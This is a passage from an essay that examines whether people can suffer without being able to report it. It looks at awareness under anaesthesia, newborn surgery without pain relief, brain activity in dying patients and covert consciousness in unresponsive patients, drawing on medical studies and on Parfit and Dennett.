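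Defenders of the technique answer that it gives patients so few ways to respond that it can't reveal a richer state even if there is one. They also think it safest to treat every response as a sign of awareness, because explaining responses away could lead anaesthetists to overlook patients who are suffering. The 2022 article *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* takes the squeezes as evidence that patients are conscious enough for some voluntary actions, even when they remember nothing later.

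The defenders seem to be right that at least some of these patients are conscious. Reflexes do not explain well how somebody could hear a question about pain, remember that two squeezes mean yes, and squeeze twice. The failure to wave is weak evidence against consciousness, since a heavily drugged person may be able to answer but lack the initiative to start a movement.

It is less certain that these patients suffer. Dennett writes that people given morphine or similar drugs commonly say the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. An anaesthetised patient who has had such a drug might truthfully signal pain that does not feel bad to her, and then she would not be suffering in the sense that matters for a hellworld. There is some evidence that patients do suffer, because half of the responders in the 2017 study showed signs of activation in the sympathetic nervous system, which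 drives the body's stress response, compared with 2.4 per cent of the other patients. But these signs don't prove distress, and the patients weren't asked in either study how much they minded.

The technique can also miss people. A patient may be too confused to follow the instruction, or may be trapped in a nightmare and hear nothing. Brain monitors, which convert the brain's electrical activity into a number, usually from 100 (wide awake) to 0 (no activity), have not solved this problem. In the 2017 study, the readings before intubation averaged 54 for responders and 42 for the rest, but both groups varied so widely that their ranges overlapped. According to the 2022 article, some measures failed to detect the ability to respond even in people who had received a paralysing drug and no anaesthetic. Imaging may eventually do better. In *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the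 isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers and found stronger links between the thalamus and the brain's default mode network in those who responded.

An honest speaker could therefore show this kind of suffering, but only by checking while the patient is awake and can answer a question with her hand. The next morning she will sincerely say that she felt nothing, and unless someone recorded a response, there may be little evidence to contradict her.

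### Inverse zombies

Mashour and LaRock (2008), in *Inverse zombies, anesthesia awareness, and the hard problem of unconsciousness*, argued that some patients who are aware during surgery are "inverse zombies", the reverse of the philosophers' zombie. An inverse zombie is conscious, but it doesn't speak, move or react to a wound, and so appears to feel nothing. If patients are aware during about 0.15 per cent of the 30 million general anaesthetics given in the United States each year, there would be about 45,000 such patients annually. That figure includes only people who remember. Mashour and LaRock also applied the idea to some people with severe brain injuries.

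They also thought these patients refute behaviourism with a real case, because the patients have feelings and cannot respond. But logical behaviourists also counted what somebody would do, and a paralysed patient would scream if the drug were not in her blood. Putnam's super-spartans are imaginary, unlike the patients, but they are harder for a behaviourist to explain away because they keep quiet even though their muscles work.

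A reader of the extracts on LessWrong objected that these patients are not proper inverse zombies. He said that a patient doesn't qualify if someone who could follow every atom in her body could detect her consciousness, and that a true inverse zombie would be more like a conscious rock. Another reader replied that the patient is an inverse zombie as far as her behaviour goes, and that Mashour and LaRock claim no more than that. Her behaviour doesn't reveal her experience, and today's monitors often don't either. But her brain works differently from an unconscious patient's, and nothing suggests that her experience would be undetectable to someone who knew all the physical facts.

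Turchin's reverse zombie differs from these patients because nobody doubts that it is conscious. People are mistaken only about how much it suffers, and being able to move a hand would not reveal the mistake. If someone asked a human reverse zombie to squeeze twice for severe pain, it would squeeze once, as a person with a slight headache would.

Surgical patients are closer to the speechless adults in Turchin's comment, but drugs stop these patients from speaking and remembering, whereas in Turchin's comment the pain itself does both. The patients show that someone can be in conscious pain, unable to speak, and later forget it, but they don't show that this can happen without drugs. They also don't support the idea that the pain is worse than any other, since a double squeeze indicates only that the patient is in pain.

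### Whether forgotten pain counts

The researchers found the amnesia reassuring. Sanders, senior author of the study of young adults, said it was "very important to note" that the patients did not remember responding. Forgetting does spare people some harm, since some patients who remember being awake develop post-traumatic stress disorder, as Mashour and LaRock point out. It may not remove every effect, because implicit memories could remain, according to the review *General Anesthesia*. But preventing the aftermath of pain does not prevent the pain itself, though some people think that only the aftermath matters. Dennett met several who said they would happily accept curare and amnesia in place of an anaesthetic.

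In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a case in which you wake up in hospital, where you need an operation that is safe but so painful that the staff give every patient a drug to forget it afterwards. You can't have an anaesthetic because the surgeon needs your cooperation. The nurse isn't sure which of two patients you are. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or you will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would hope that he was the first patient, and most readers agree, even though this means hoping for a life with nine more hours of agony.

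The ten hours seem not to matter because they are over, rather than because they left no memory. The patient who is still waiting knows that he will forget his operation too, and he dreads it anyway. The case therefore shows that people care less about their own past pain than about their own future pain. It doesn't show that forgotten pain doesn't count, and it suggests that the prospect of forgetting gives people little comfort.

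The preference is also weaker when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagines hearing that his mother, who lives far away, faces months of suffering before she dies, and then learning that she has already suffered and died. He would not be much relieved. If a surgeon told us that our mother had been awake during her operation last week, most of us would not think it was fine just because it was over and she had forgotten it.

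Parfit's own account of personal identity offers a better argument for discounting forgotten pain. He held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character. Amnesia cuts some of the links between the woman on the operating table and the woman who later goes home. If concern for oneself should follow these links, the woman who goes home has less reason to be troubled by what the woman on the table felt. It may then be rational for her to stay calm when the anaesthetist tells her what happened, and to accept a drug that would cause such an episode.

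This argument may show that the pain matters less to the woman who goes home, but it doesn't make the pain any milder during the operation. It implies that the woman on the table is more like another person, and other people's pain counts. The memory loss also separates her only from her later self. During the operation she still remembers signing the consent form that morning, so when she signed it she had as much reason to fear the pain as if she were going to remember it.

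The argument is stronger if the forgetting happens very fast. Dennett mentions the researcher Brazier's suggestion that anaesthesia may be a continuous amnesia, in which the brain loses each moment as it passes. A brain in that state might never hold a signal long enough to recognise it as pain, and Dennett was inclined to say that unrecognised pain is not pain. But a patient who can keep a question in mind, work out the answer and squeeze the right number of times is not forgetting that quickly.

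Pain that somebody forgets an hour later should count about as much as the same pain remembered, apart from any harm the memory would have done. If that is right, the same holds for a newborn, who will not remember an operation either and cannot ask for an anaesthetic beforehand.

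## Newborn babies operated on without pain relief

Well into the 1980s, many newborn babies had major surgery with a drug that stopped them moving and little or nothing for the pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a figure from that decade for surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes by itself after birth. For this operation, 77 per cent of newborns received either a muscle relaxant alone or a muscle relaxant and nitrous oxide, which dulls pain but is too weak to be a general anaesthetic by itself.

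It is less clear how common the practice was elsewhere. In 1991, a letter published in the Los Angeles Times as *Search for Relief From Pain* disputed a journalist's claim that, until recently, almost all premature babies had surgery without any anaesthetic. The letter's writer, the assistant director of a newborn unit in California, called the claim "totally baseless" and said that babies in the writer's own care had received adequate pain relief.

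The public learned of the practice through Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who weighed 1 pound 11 ounces (about 765 grams). The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001) recounts that he had the duct operation with only pancuronium, a paralysing drug similar to curare, and died a month later. A doctor had assured his mother that he would have an anaesthetic, but she learned from his medical records that he hadn't. After The Washington Post published her account, other parents came forward with similar stories. The Los Angeles Times' *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies* reports that in September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia wherever possible for operations on babies.

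### Why doctors withheld anaesthetics

One reason was the belief that newborns' nervous systems are too immature for them to feel pain. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces the denial of infant pain back to 1890, through early students of child development, behavioural psychologists and paediatricians. Some early researchers pricked babies with pins and expected them to pull away one limb. The babies squirmed with their whole bodies instead, and the researchers concluded that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was not involved. Other doctors pointed out that many of a newborn's nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals.

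Anand and Hickey answered both points in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus* (1988). Adults also carry pain signals along fibres with little or no myelin. A lack of myelin slows signals but doesn't stop them, and they have a shorter distance to travel in a newborn's body. The fibres that run from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, connect with the cortex between 20 and 24 weeks of gestation. Later pinprick studies also found reactions beyond squirming. In one, 124 healthy newborns drew in their limbs and grimaced, cried or did both.

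It had also seemed plausible that babies would have a high pain threshold, to protect them during birth. Newborns do have high levels of endorphins, the body's own opioids. But relieving pain in an adult requires a level in the spinal fluid 10,000 times higher than the highest anyone had recorded in a newborn.

Ronald Poland, a Detroit specialist in newborn medicine, told the Los Angeles Times of a feeling among doctors that very small babies might not feel as much pain "and might not remember it later". Only the first point is about whether the baby suffers during the operation, since the second would be equally true of an adult who had taken Dennett's mixture of curare and a drug that erases memory.

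The most respectable reason for withholding pain relief was the danger of the drugs. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988), in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, attribute the widespread reliance on nitrous oxide and muscle relaxants to concern about side effects. A doctor could share this concern and still be certain that babies feel pain. But many hospitals carried on as before even after Robinson and Gregory showed in 1981 that premature babies could safely have duct surgery under fentanyl, a strong opioid. Anand and Hickey noticed that even Robinson and Gregory justified using fentanyl by "philosophic objections" rather than a physiological reason.

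### The 1987 trial

In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery*, Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green (1987) randomly divided 16 premature babies who needed the duct operation into two groups of eight. All 16 received the usual treatment, nitrous oxide and curare, and one group also received fentanyl, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn* (Anand, 1985), an Oxford doctoral thesis that includes the trial, reports that researchers took blood before and after surgery and again at 6, 12 and 24 hours, and collected urine for three days.

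The babies who did not get fentanyl had significantly larger changes in adrenaline, noradrenaline, several steroid hormones and glucagon, which raises blood sugar. Their blood sugar and lactate also changed more. On the second and third days, their urine contained more of a substance that the body releases when it breaks down muscle. They had circulatory and metabolic complications after the operation and, according to Yuki and colleagues, needed more help from a ventilator.

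The trial had only eight babies in each group, and all of them had the same operation. The researchers claimed only that preventing the stress response "may be associated with" a better outcome. Both groups also had nitrous oxide, so the trial compared weak pain relief with strong pain relief and gave no direct evidence about babies who had none. In 1988, Anand and colleagues published a second trial, in which 36 newborns, most of them full-term, had various operations with or without halothane, an anaesthetic gas. The babies without halothane again had higher stress hormone levels and more complications, which made it less likely that the first result was a fluke or peculiar to fentanyl.

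These results undermined the argument from risk, because they suggested that withholding an anaesthetic was itself dangerous. A surgeon could accept this without taking a view on what babies feel.

The risks remain, however. *Anesthesia-induced Developmental Neurotoxicity in Pediatric Population* reports that nearly all anaesthetics increase the death of nerve cells in young laboratory animals. Fentanyl is now the most common painkiller and sedative for premature babies on ventilators, but according to *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates*, evidence that it helps them is still limited. In the only large multi-hospital trial of continuous fentanyl, the infusion lowered pain scores during procedures in the first three days, but it had no effect on the prolonged pain of ventilation, and more of the babies who received it were still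 on a ventilator after a week.

### Bodily stress and felt pain

The trial measured hormones, and adrenaline can rise without any feeling. Yuki and colleagues list cold, blood loss and altered blood flow among the triggers of the same response. Because the babies were randomly assigned to get fentanyl or not, these triggers should have been about equally common in both groups, and the hormonal difference between the groups probably came from the wound's signals. But those signals can reach the glands through pathways that need not involve the cortex, and fentanyl could have blocked them whether or not the baby would have felt anything.

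Anand and Hickey acknowledged that none of their data showed whether newborns experience these signals as pain like that of older children and adults. The American Academy of Pediatrics went further, saying that even premature babies can feel deep pain during surgery.

Some of the behavioural evidence in Anand and Hickey's review bears more directly on what babies experience. In one controlled study, 90 per cent of newborns behaved differently for more than 22 hours after circumcision, compared with 16 per cent of babies who had not had the operation. In a similar study, babies who received a local anaesthetic showed no such change. A brief reflex, such as pulling a foot away, cannot easily explain changes that last this long, but they may reflect soreness after the operation rather than pain during it.

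### Recordings from the infant brain

Behaviour can also mislead in both directions. Anand told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that premature babies may have too little muscle tone to flinch, and that a tube down the throat can silence a crying baby. But Duff, Moultrie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* that some babies score high on clinical pain scales during a nappy change. Researchers at University College London therefore began to record babies' brain activity, work described in KQED's *How babies experience pain is a mystery and that's a problem*.

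In 2006, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues reported on 18 babies who needed a heel lance, a jab used to take a blood sample. They shone near-infrared light through the skull to track changes in the brain's blood supply. Even in babies of 25 weeks' gestation, the lance produced a response in the sensory area of the cortex on the opposite side of the brain. A harmless touch to the heel produced no such response, even when the foot jerked back, so the reflex does not explain the activity in the cortex.

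The cortex can also respond when a baby's behaviour doesn't change, according to Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*. They also report that sugar solution, which hospitals give babies to relieve pain, lowers their pain scores without reducing the brain's response. Perhaps the sugar calms a baby's face without easing the pain. Or perhaps the recording detects a signal arriving in the cortex but misses the part of the experience that sugar makes more bearable.

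Goksan and colleagues later pricked the feet of 10 adults and 10 babies less than a week old while a scanner tracked blood oxygen throughout the brain. Of the 20 regions that became active in adults, 18 also became active in the babies. These included the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity in adults closely follows how unpleasant a pain seems. The two exceptions were the amygdala, which contributes to fear, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps a person judge how good or bad something is and anticipate what comes next.

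The babies' brains also reacted to weaker pricks. A force of 128 millinewtons activated 14 per cent of the infant brain but less than 1 per cent of the adult brain, and even four times that force activated only 9 per cent of the adult brain. We can't conclude from this that babies feel the prick more intensely, because their skin is thinner and connections that later disappear may spread activity more widely. Activity significantly tracked the strength of the prick in 11 regions of the adults' brains but in none of the babies'.

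Duff and colleagues used a more demanding method. They looked in 37 newborns for a pattern of activity across the whole brain that predicts how much pain adults say they feel, which earlier researchers had found and then confirmed in more than 40 separate groups. The newborns showed the pattern, and in these babies it did become stronger with a stronger prick. A second pattern, which in adults reflects the influence of expectation, motivation and a sense of control, appeared in the adults but not the babies.

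In 2025, Laura Jones, Lorenzo Fabrizi and colleagues reported a similar division in the journal *Pain*. They examined resting brain scans of 372 babies at different stages of development. The network that handles the location and intensity of pain resembled the adult network by about 34 to 36 weeks of gestation, and the network that handles its unpleasantness did so by about 36 to 38 weeks. The network adults use to interpret pain was still immature after 42 weeks. The babies were not in pain during the scans, so the study shows which connections were in place, not what any baby felt.

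We interpret all this evidence about infants by comparing them with adults, as Putnam's doctors used ordinary people's brain spikes to interpret the X-worlders. A brain region may also have a different function in an infant. Still, the comparison is much more reasonable for a newborn than for a stranger from another world, because her brain will grow into that of a person who can report pain. The babies who were scanned also received only a prick, which adults rated as mildly painful and which did not upset the babies. Nobody has scanned a baby during surgery without an anaesthetic.

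### A trace without a memory

No adult can describe an operation from the first week of life, so doctors who said that babies would not remember were right in that sense, but the operation still affects them afterward. Researchers in Toronto began to study the later effects of early pain in the late 1990s, according to Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain*.

In the best-known of these studies, Anna Taddio and colleagues (1997) filmed 87 infants at a routine vaccination four or six months after birth. Some of the boys had been circumcised as newborns in a trial that randomly assigned them a numbing cream or a placebo. The person who scored the films didn't know which group each infant was in. When the needle went in, the share of time spent crying rose by about 54 percentage points in the placebo group and 25 points in uncircumcised infants. The boys who had received the cream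 fell in between on every measure of pain.

Families choose circumcision, so the circumcised and uncircumcised boys may have differed in other ways. But the cream was assigned at random, so the pain itself, or at least the signals that the cream blocked, probably helped cause the stronger reaction months later.

An event can have this effect without being recalled because the nervous system stores the past in several ways. An infant may flinch faster at a needle, without recalling any particular episode, because its nerves have become more sensitive or because it has learned to link being held down with being hurt. Anand and Hickey suggested that early pain might survive in "procedural memory", which stores habits and skills and which nobody can consciously recall.

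The trace removes the factual basis for saying that forgotten pain has no consequences. But it does not prove that the original event felt like anything, since nerves in the spinal cord can become more sensitive by themselves.

### Whether newborns are conscious

In *How do babies feel pain?* (2015), Ranger and Grunau ask whether infants' reactions are reflexes or signs of conscious feeling. Tim Bayne and colleagues argue in *Consciousness in the Cradle* (2023) that consciousness is probably present at birth or shortly afterwards, and may begin in the last third of pregnancy. Because babies can't report their experiences, the researchers check whether newborns show several signs that accompany consciousness in adults.

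In one test, researchers repeat a pattern of tones until the listener expects it, then break the pattern. In adults, the brain's later response to the break depends on keeping track of the pattern over several seconds, and tends to disappear when a person is unconscious. Newborns show a comparable response, and there is some evidence of one before birth. Bayne and colleagues also consider attention, the combining of information from different senses, and the way large brain networks coordinate their activity. Each sign could be explained without consciousness, but such explanations become harder to believe as the signs accumulate.

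In *Are Infants Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher Claudia Passos-Ferreira examines what each of the leading scientific theories of consciousness implies about infants, and concludes that newborns are probably conscious. Her method is useful because the conclusion need not depend on choosing the correct theory.

Sceptics think experience requires abilities that babies acquire later. Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes (2003) tentatively put the start of conscious awareness at 12 to 15 months, partly because they connect it with the ability to think about one's own mental states. Stuart Derbyshire (2006), writing in the *British Medical Journal* about the fetus, argued that pain is more than a signal of damage because it has a meaning, which a child learns after birth from the people who respond to its distress. If he was right, a baby on her first day has had little time to develop the capacity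 for pain, even though her body already signals damage.

This argument seems to confuse hurting with understanding that one is hurt. An adult who burns a hand may call the sensation pain, worry about a scar and remember an earlier burn. A newborn can do none of this, but a burn may still feel awful to her before she can classify it. Derbyshire later moderated his view. In a 2020 article with John Bockmann, he accepted that even a fetus might feel an immediate kind of pain without reflecting on it.

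The case for early consciousness also has a weakness. Researchers chose the signs of consciousness by studying adults, and newborns can't confirm that these signs mean the same thing in them. Early consciousness is still the better-supported view, because much of the adult brain's response to pain is already in place at birth. Sceptics who think the experience of pain arrives a year later have to explain why.

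It is harder to say how much a conscious newborn suffers. Wilkinson and Zayegh (2020), in *Valuing life and evaluating suffering in infants with life-limiting illness*, point out that much of what makes pain bad is its emotional side, the part that makes us want it to stop. If that side were weak in infants, their pain would matter less. Infants aged one to three months cry for about two hours a day on average, which in an older person would usually mean severe distress. Wilkinson and Zayegh are reluctant to dismiss this evidence, though they admit that an infant's mental state may not match its crying.

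A newborn lacks the second brain pattern, so she expects nothing and cannot dread the next incision. But she also can't tell herself that the operation will help her or that it will soon be over, as adults do to make pain bearable.

### Mistaking silence for evidence

A baby can't say that the scalpel hurts. If she is paralysed with curare, she can't cry either, and years later she won't remember the operation. All of this is true whether she is in agony or feels nothing, so none of it gave doctors a reason to believe that she felt nothing.

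Newborns who could move cried and grimaced when something hurt them, but many doctors attributed this to reflexes. They would have accepted the same grimace as a sign of pain in an adult, who could also have told them that it hurt. In practice, they counted other signs of pain only in patients who could speak, which excluded all newborns.

Inferring suffering from silence would be no better. A six-week embryo can't tell us anything, but that isn't evidence that it suffers. How much evidence a being's silence provides depends on whether it could have reported suffering.

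In 1980, a truthful adviser who knew the whole medical literature would have had to say that no study had demonstrated felt pain in newborns, largely because few researchers had looked for it. The stress of surgery didn't show in the babies' behaviour, but blood tests revealed it once researchers measured the right hormones. Whatever the babies felt was harder to detect, and even now researchers can only estimate it by comparing infant brains with those of adults who can say what they feel.

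## Dying and unresponsive patients

Turchin also placed hidden suffering in "patients just before death". A newborn who has an operation may live for another eighty years, so researchers can later look for traces of what it did to her. Adults who woke under curare could complain, and a doctor could take the drug to find out whether they were right. Neither method can correct a mistake about dying patients. If people commonly feel something dreadful in their last few minutes, they can't report it afterwards, and neither could a doctor who went through the same thing.

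The closest substitute for a dead person's account is an interview with someone whose heart stopped and whom doctors revived. But Live Science's *Surges of activity in the dying human brain* points out that survivors' brains, unlike those of people who died, did not permanently stop working.

### What survivors of cardiac arrest remember

*AWAreness during REsuscitation* (2023) describes a study at 25 hospital sites. While staff tried to restart a patient's heart, researchers used a computer and headphones to test whether the patient was taking anything in. They also measured the brain's oxygen level and recorded its electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to HealthManagement.org's *Consciousness and awareness in cardiac arrest*, the study included 567 patients, of whom 9.3 per cent survived. About half of the survivors completed an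 interview, and 39.3 per cent of those interviewed reported memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness. That comes to roughly 53 survivors, 28 interviews and 11 people who reported such experiences, or about one in fifty of all the patients.

It is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. Survivors probably had shorter arrests and healthier brains than the people who died, so they may have been more capable of having any experience. But people who die also go through a later stage that no survivor reaches, and anything they feel then is missing from the interviews.

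Forgetting removes more of the evidence. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of patients in Vienna, notes that people revived after a cardiac arrest generally recall nothing of the acute period. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* summarises an earlier study of 2,060 arrests, in which 39 per cent of the survivors felt they had been aware but could not recall any events. Another 9 per cent described a transcendent experience, and 2 per cent explicitly remembered seeing and hearing what happened around them.

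Most accounts of near-death experiences are peaceful. Lab Online's *Survivors of cardiac arrest recall experience of death* (2023) mentions a feeling of being separate from the body and watching events without pain or distress. But *Explanation of near-death experiences*, a review of case reports and interviews, cites a study in which 11 of 55 people had a negative experience, and suggests that people may prefer to keep disturbing experiences to themselves. In *Prevalence of near-death experiences in people with and without REM sleep intrusion*, a survey covering 35 countries, almost half of the experiences were stressful. That survey included people who had never been in danger of dying, so its figure may not apply to cardiac arrest.

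The interviews may also shape the answers. *Near-death experiences after cardiac arrest*, a review of 11 interview studies, found that what survivors reported tended to follow the wording of the questionnaires. The share of survivors with a near-death experience ranged from 6.3 to 39.3 per cent across studies. These accounts are decent evidence that some people experience something around the time of a cardiac arrest, but weak evidence of how often those experiences are pleasant, even among survivors.

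### Awake during resuscitation

A few people have communicated while dying. Chest compressions sometimes push enough blood to the brain to wake a person whose heart is not pumping. *CPR-Induced Consciousness during Ventricular Fibrillation* lists such cases, including some patients who never recovered. One of them, a 62-year-old man, reached for the tube in his throat but stopped when staff told him the compressions were keeping him alive. He later wiggled his toes and gave a thumbs-up on request. A 64-year-old woman said she wanted the resuscitation to stop.

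In a Canadian case from 1994, a 57-year-old man thrashed about and pulled at his ventilation mask. Staff restrained his limbs and gave him midazolam, a sedative that also blocks memory, and succinylcholine, which paralyses the muscles. He died. The sedative may well have made him unconscious, but the paralysing drug would have made him look calm even if he was conscious. His treatment resembled the combination of curare and an amnesia-inducing drug that Dennett asked readers to imagine.

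Other patients show no sign of being awake. *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation* describes people who lay still during compressions and later recalled what they had seen and heard. A patient like this who died would leave no trace of having been awake, except perhaps in a recording of brain activity.

### Recordings of dying brains

When the heart stops, a person faints within seconds, and the EEG slows, weakens and soon goes flat. An accidental finding led Jimo Borjigin, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, to doubt the natural conclusion that the mind has gone too. According to National Geographic's *In Dying Brains, Signs of Heightened Consciousness* (2013), three rats died overnight during one of her experiments, and the recordings contained strong peaks of brain activity around the moment of death.

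For *Surge of neurophysiological coherence and connectivity in the dying brain* (2013), Borjigin and her colleagues implanted electrodes in nine rats, anaesthetised them and stopped their hearts. Within 30 seconds, before the EEG went flat, all nine rats had a burst of synchronised gamma waves that exceeded the levels found in waking rats. Gamma waves are fast rhythms, above about 25 cycles a second, that many researchers associate with consciousness.

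Bruce Greyson and two colleagues at the University of Virginia replied in a letter, *Surge of neurophysiological activity in the dying brain*, that nobody could establish what the rats were experiencing, if anything. The burst also contained only a tiny fraction of the electrical power measured just before the arrest. Every rat had it, whereas only 10 to 20 per cent of people who survive a cardiac arrest report a near-death experience. Shaw (2024), in *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, recounts Borjigin's answer to this last point, which is that patients differ from one another far more than laboratory rats do, and that many of them may have had an experience and forgotten it by the time they woke. This may be true, but it means that a survivor who remembers nothing is hardly evidence against her theory.

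Researchers have recorded similar bursts in people. Shaw describes a 2009 study in which all seven terminally ill patients had a spike of activity, usually lasting 30 to 80 seconds, as their blood pressure disappeared. The monitors reduced the EEG to a single number, and the underlying signal was preserved for only one patient. The same group later studied 35 patients. Koch (2023), in *Do not go gently into that good night*, reports spikes in 46 per cent of critically ill patients who died and in none of those who were already brain-dead. In 2022, *Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* reported a rise in gamma activity in an 87-year-old man who happened to be on a full EEG when he died.

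The most detailed recordings come from Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues (2023), in *Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations*, a study from Borjigin's laboratory. The researchers reviewed the records of four comatose patients who had died in intensive care while connected to an EEG, after doctors took them off their ventilators with their families' agreement. Three had brain damage from a cardiac arrest and one from a haemorrhage. None had shown any voluntary behaviour in the last 24 hours.

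In two of the four patients, gamma activity rose within seconds of the ventilator's removal, in some regions to several hundred times its earlier strength. The activity also became more coordinated between distant parts of the brain and within an area towards the back where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Some neuroscientists call this area a "hot zone" for consciousness, partly because activity there predicts what sleeping people will say they dreamed. The other two had no gamma surge.

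Xu and colleagues say that the surge suggests conscious processing but does not demonstrate it, because none of the patients survived to say whether they had experienced anything. A seizure could also explain the surge. Both patients who had a surge had a history of seizures, and Koch thinks that a brain starved of oxygen is an ideal place for a seizure to start. Xu and colleagues found no sign of one in the last hours, though scalp electrodes can miss a seizure deep in the brain. Muscle activity and movement contaminated some of the signal, but probably not enough to account for all of it. Shaw suspects that the surge begins in the amygdala, deep in the brain, and only appears to come from the cortex. He also doubts that gamma waves track consciousness reliably, because absolute gamma power in Borjigin's rats was about the same under anaesthesia as when they were awake.

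Even if these doubts are mistaken and both patients were conscious, we still don't know whether they were at peace or terrified, because the hot zone is active during both good dreams and nightmares. The somatosensory cortices responded first. They register sensations from the body and receive signals from the part of the brainstem that controls breathing, so their activity might reflect a feeling of suffocation. Xu and colleagues interpret it instead as part of an automatic effort to keep the body alive, which might not feel like anything. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis*, a speculative paper from 2026, treats both heaven and hell as possible final dreams, and we couldn't tell the two apart from any recording made so far.

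Michigan Medicine's *Evidence of conscious-like activity in the dying brain* recommends larger studies that include patients who survive a cardiac arrest while on an EEG. If those with a surge reported experiences and those without one did not, the surge would be much stronger evidence of experience. Another approach, used in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, is to study operations in which surgeons cool the body and deliberately stop the circulation. Both methods again depend on survivors, so researchers would have to assume that a surge means the same thing in a brain that recovers as in one that doesn't. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody could check it. Researchers could still apply a better theory to the recordings of Xu's four patients long after their deaths.

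### Following instructions without moving

Xu's patients counted as unconscious because they did not respond. Other patients in this condition have turned out to understand what people say to them. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the first such case, which Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in 2006. A woman of 23 had been in a vegetative state for five months after an accident, which means that her eyes opened but she gave no sign of awareness. The test went roughly as follows:

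1. The patient lies in a scanner that uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track blood flow in the brain.
2. A researcher asks her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her home.
3. In healthy people, these two tasks activate different regions. The researchers check whether the patient's brain shows the same two patterns when she hears the same two instructions.

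Hers did. Later teams adapted the method to EEG, for example by asking patients to imagine opening and closing a hand. Neurologists call the condition cognitive motor dissociation because the patient can imagine an action but does not carry it out.

Researchers look for brain activity that the patient keeps up and repeats over several minutes, because the word "tennis" alone might activate part of the brain, as a familiar word might do in sleep. It is hard to see how she could sustain and repeat the activity without understanding the instruction and holding it in mind.

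*Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* reports that the first large study detected such responses in about 10 per cent of vegetative patients. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled results from six centres in several countries. Of 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed them in the scanner or on the EEG. Some of the 241 had shown small signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 who seemed entirely unconscious, 28 (one in five) responded. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper on suffering in these patients, gives a figure of up to one in four for apparently vegetative patients, a little higher than the one in five Bodien and colleagues found in that group.

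Patients with a head injury responded far more often (about 36 per cent) than those whose brains had been short of oxygen, usually after a cardiac arrest (4 of 45). Three of Xu's four patients were in the second group, so covert awareness was possible in them but not especially likely. Rates also varied between centres, from 2 to 45 per cent. Many of the patients had survived for months and had reached a specialist hospital, so those who died early are largely missing from these figures as well.

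A patient who fails the test is somewhat less likely to be aware, but she may still be conscious, and the result shouldn't be treated as a finding that she isn't. Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 people who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, and 69 of them showed no response on fMRI or EEG. In earlier trials, the methods missed up to 30 per cent of healthy volunteers. The tasks require hearing, language, short-term memory and several minutes of concentration, and a patient's alertness can change from one hour to the next. The analysis is also deliberately strict, because researchers want to avoid telling a family that someone is aware when she isn't. There was little agreement between the fMRI and EEG results on which patients responded. Among the 79 unresponsive patients who had both tests, 36 passed at least one, compared with 13 of the 101 who had only an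 EEG.

Feeling pain also requires much less than passing the test does. Neither a newborn nor a dog could imagine playing tennis, but few people would conclude that they can't feel pain. Koch mentions a method that needs no cooperation from the patient. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response. This could detect consciousness in someone who has lost language, though it would not by itself show whether she was in pain.

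When patients do respond, the tests have shown that they are conscious, but not how they feel. Researchers could in principle ask a patient whether she is in pain, and she could answer by imagining playing tennis for "yes" or walking through her house for "no". Her answer would be the best available evidence about her pain, but only some patients could give one.

### Judging distress from the outside

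Most doctors and nurses have no access to such tests and must judge by what they can observe. *The ethical and legal aspects of palliative sedation in severely brain-injured patients*, a French paper from 2011, lists the usual signs of pain as high blood pressure, a fast heartbeat, rapid breathing, wincing, and movement in response to something painful. It adds that patients who look calm and show none of these signs probably need no sedation.

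This rule works only if the patient's body can still produce the signs. When Xu's patients came off their ventilators, heart rate rose in two of them but not in the other two. Xu and colleagues think the nerves that regulate the heart were badly damaged in the second pair. A nurse watching the heart monitor would have seen no sign of distress in those two, whatever they felt. Breathlessness is just as hard to judge. A rattle in the throat is a sign of fluid in the airway, but nobody can tell from it whether the patient feels that she is drowning.

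The obvious way to check an observer's rating is to compare it with the patient's own, but this only works if the patient can give one. Even if the two agree closely in patients who can speak, relying on observers for patients who can't means assuming that the agreement carries over, though these patients' faces, muscles and hearts may respond quite differently. The assumption is reasonable for most dying patients, who could speak until recently, but less so for patients with severe brain damage.

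The French paper also argued that vegetative patients feel no pain, because signals from an injury get no further than the first stage of processing in the cortex. Bodien's results make it hard to say this of everyone with the diagnosis, since the cortex of a patient who can hold an instruction in mind for several minutes is doing more than receiving signals.

### Sedation at the end of life

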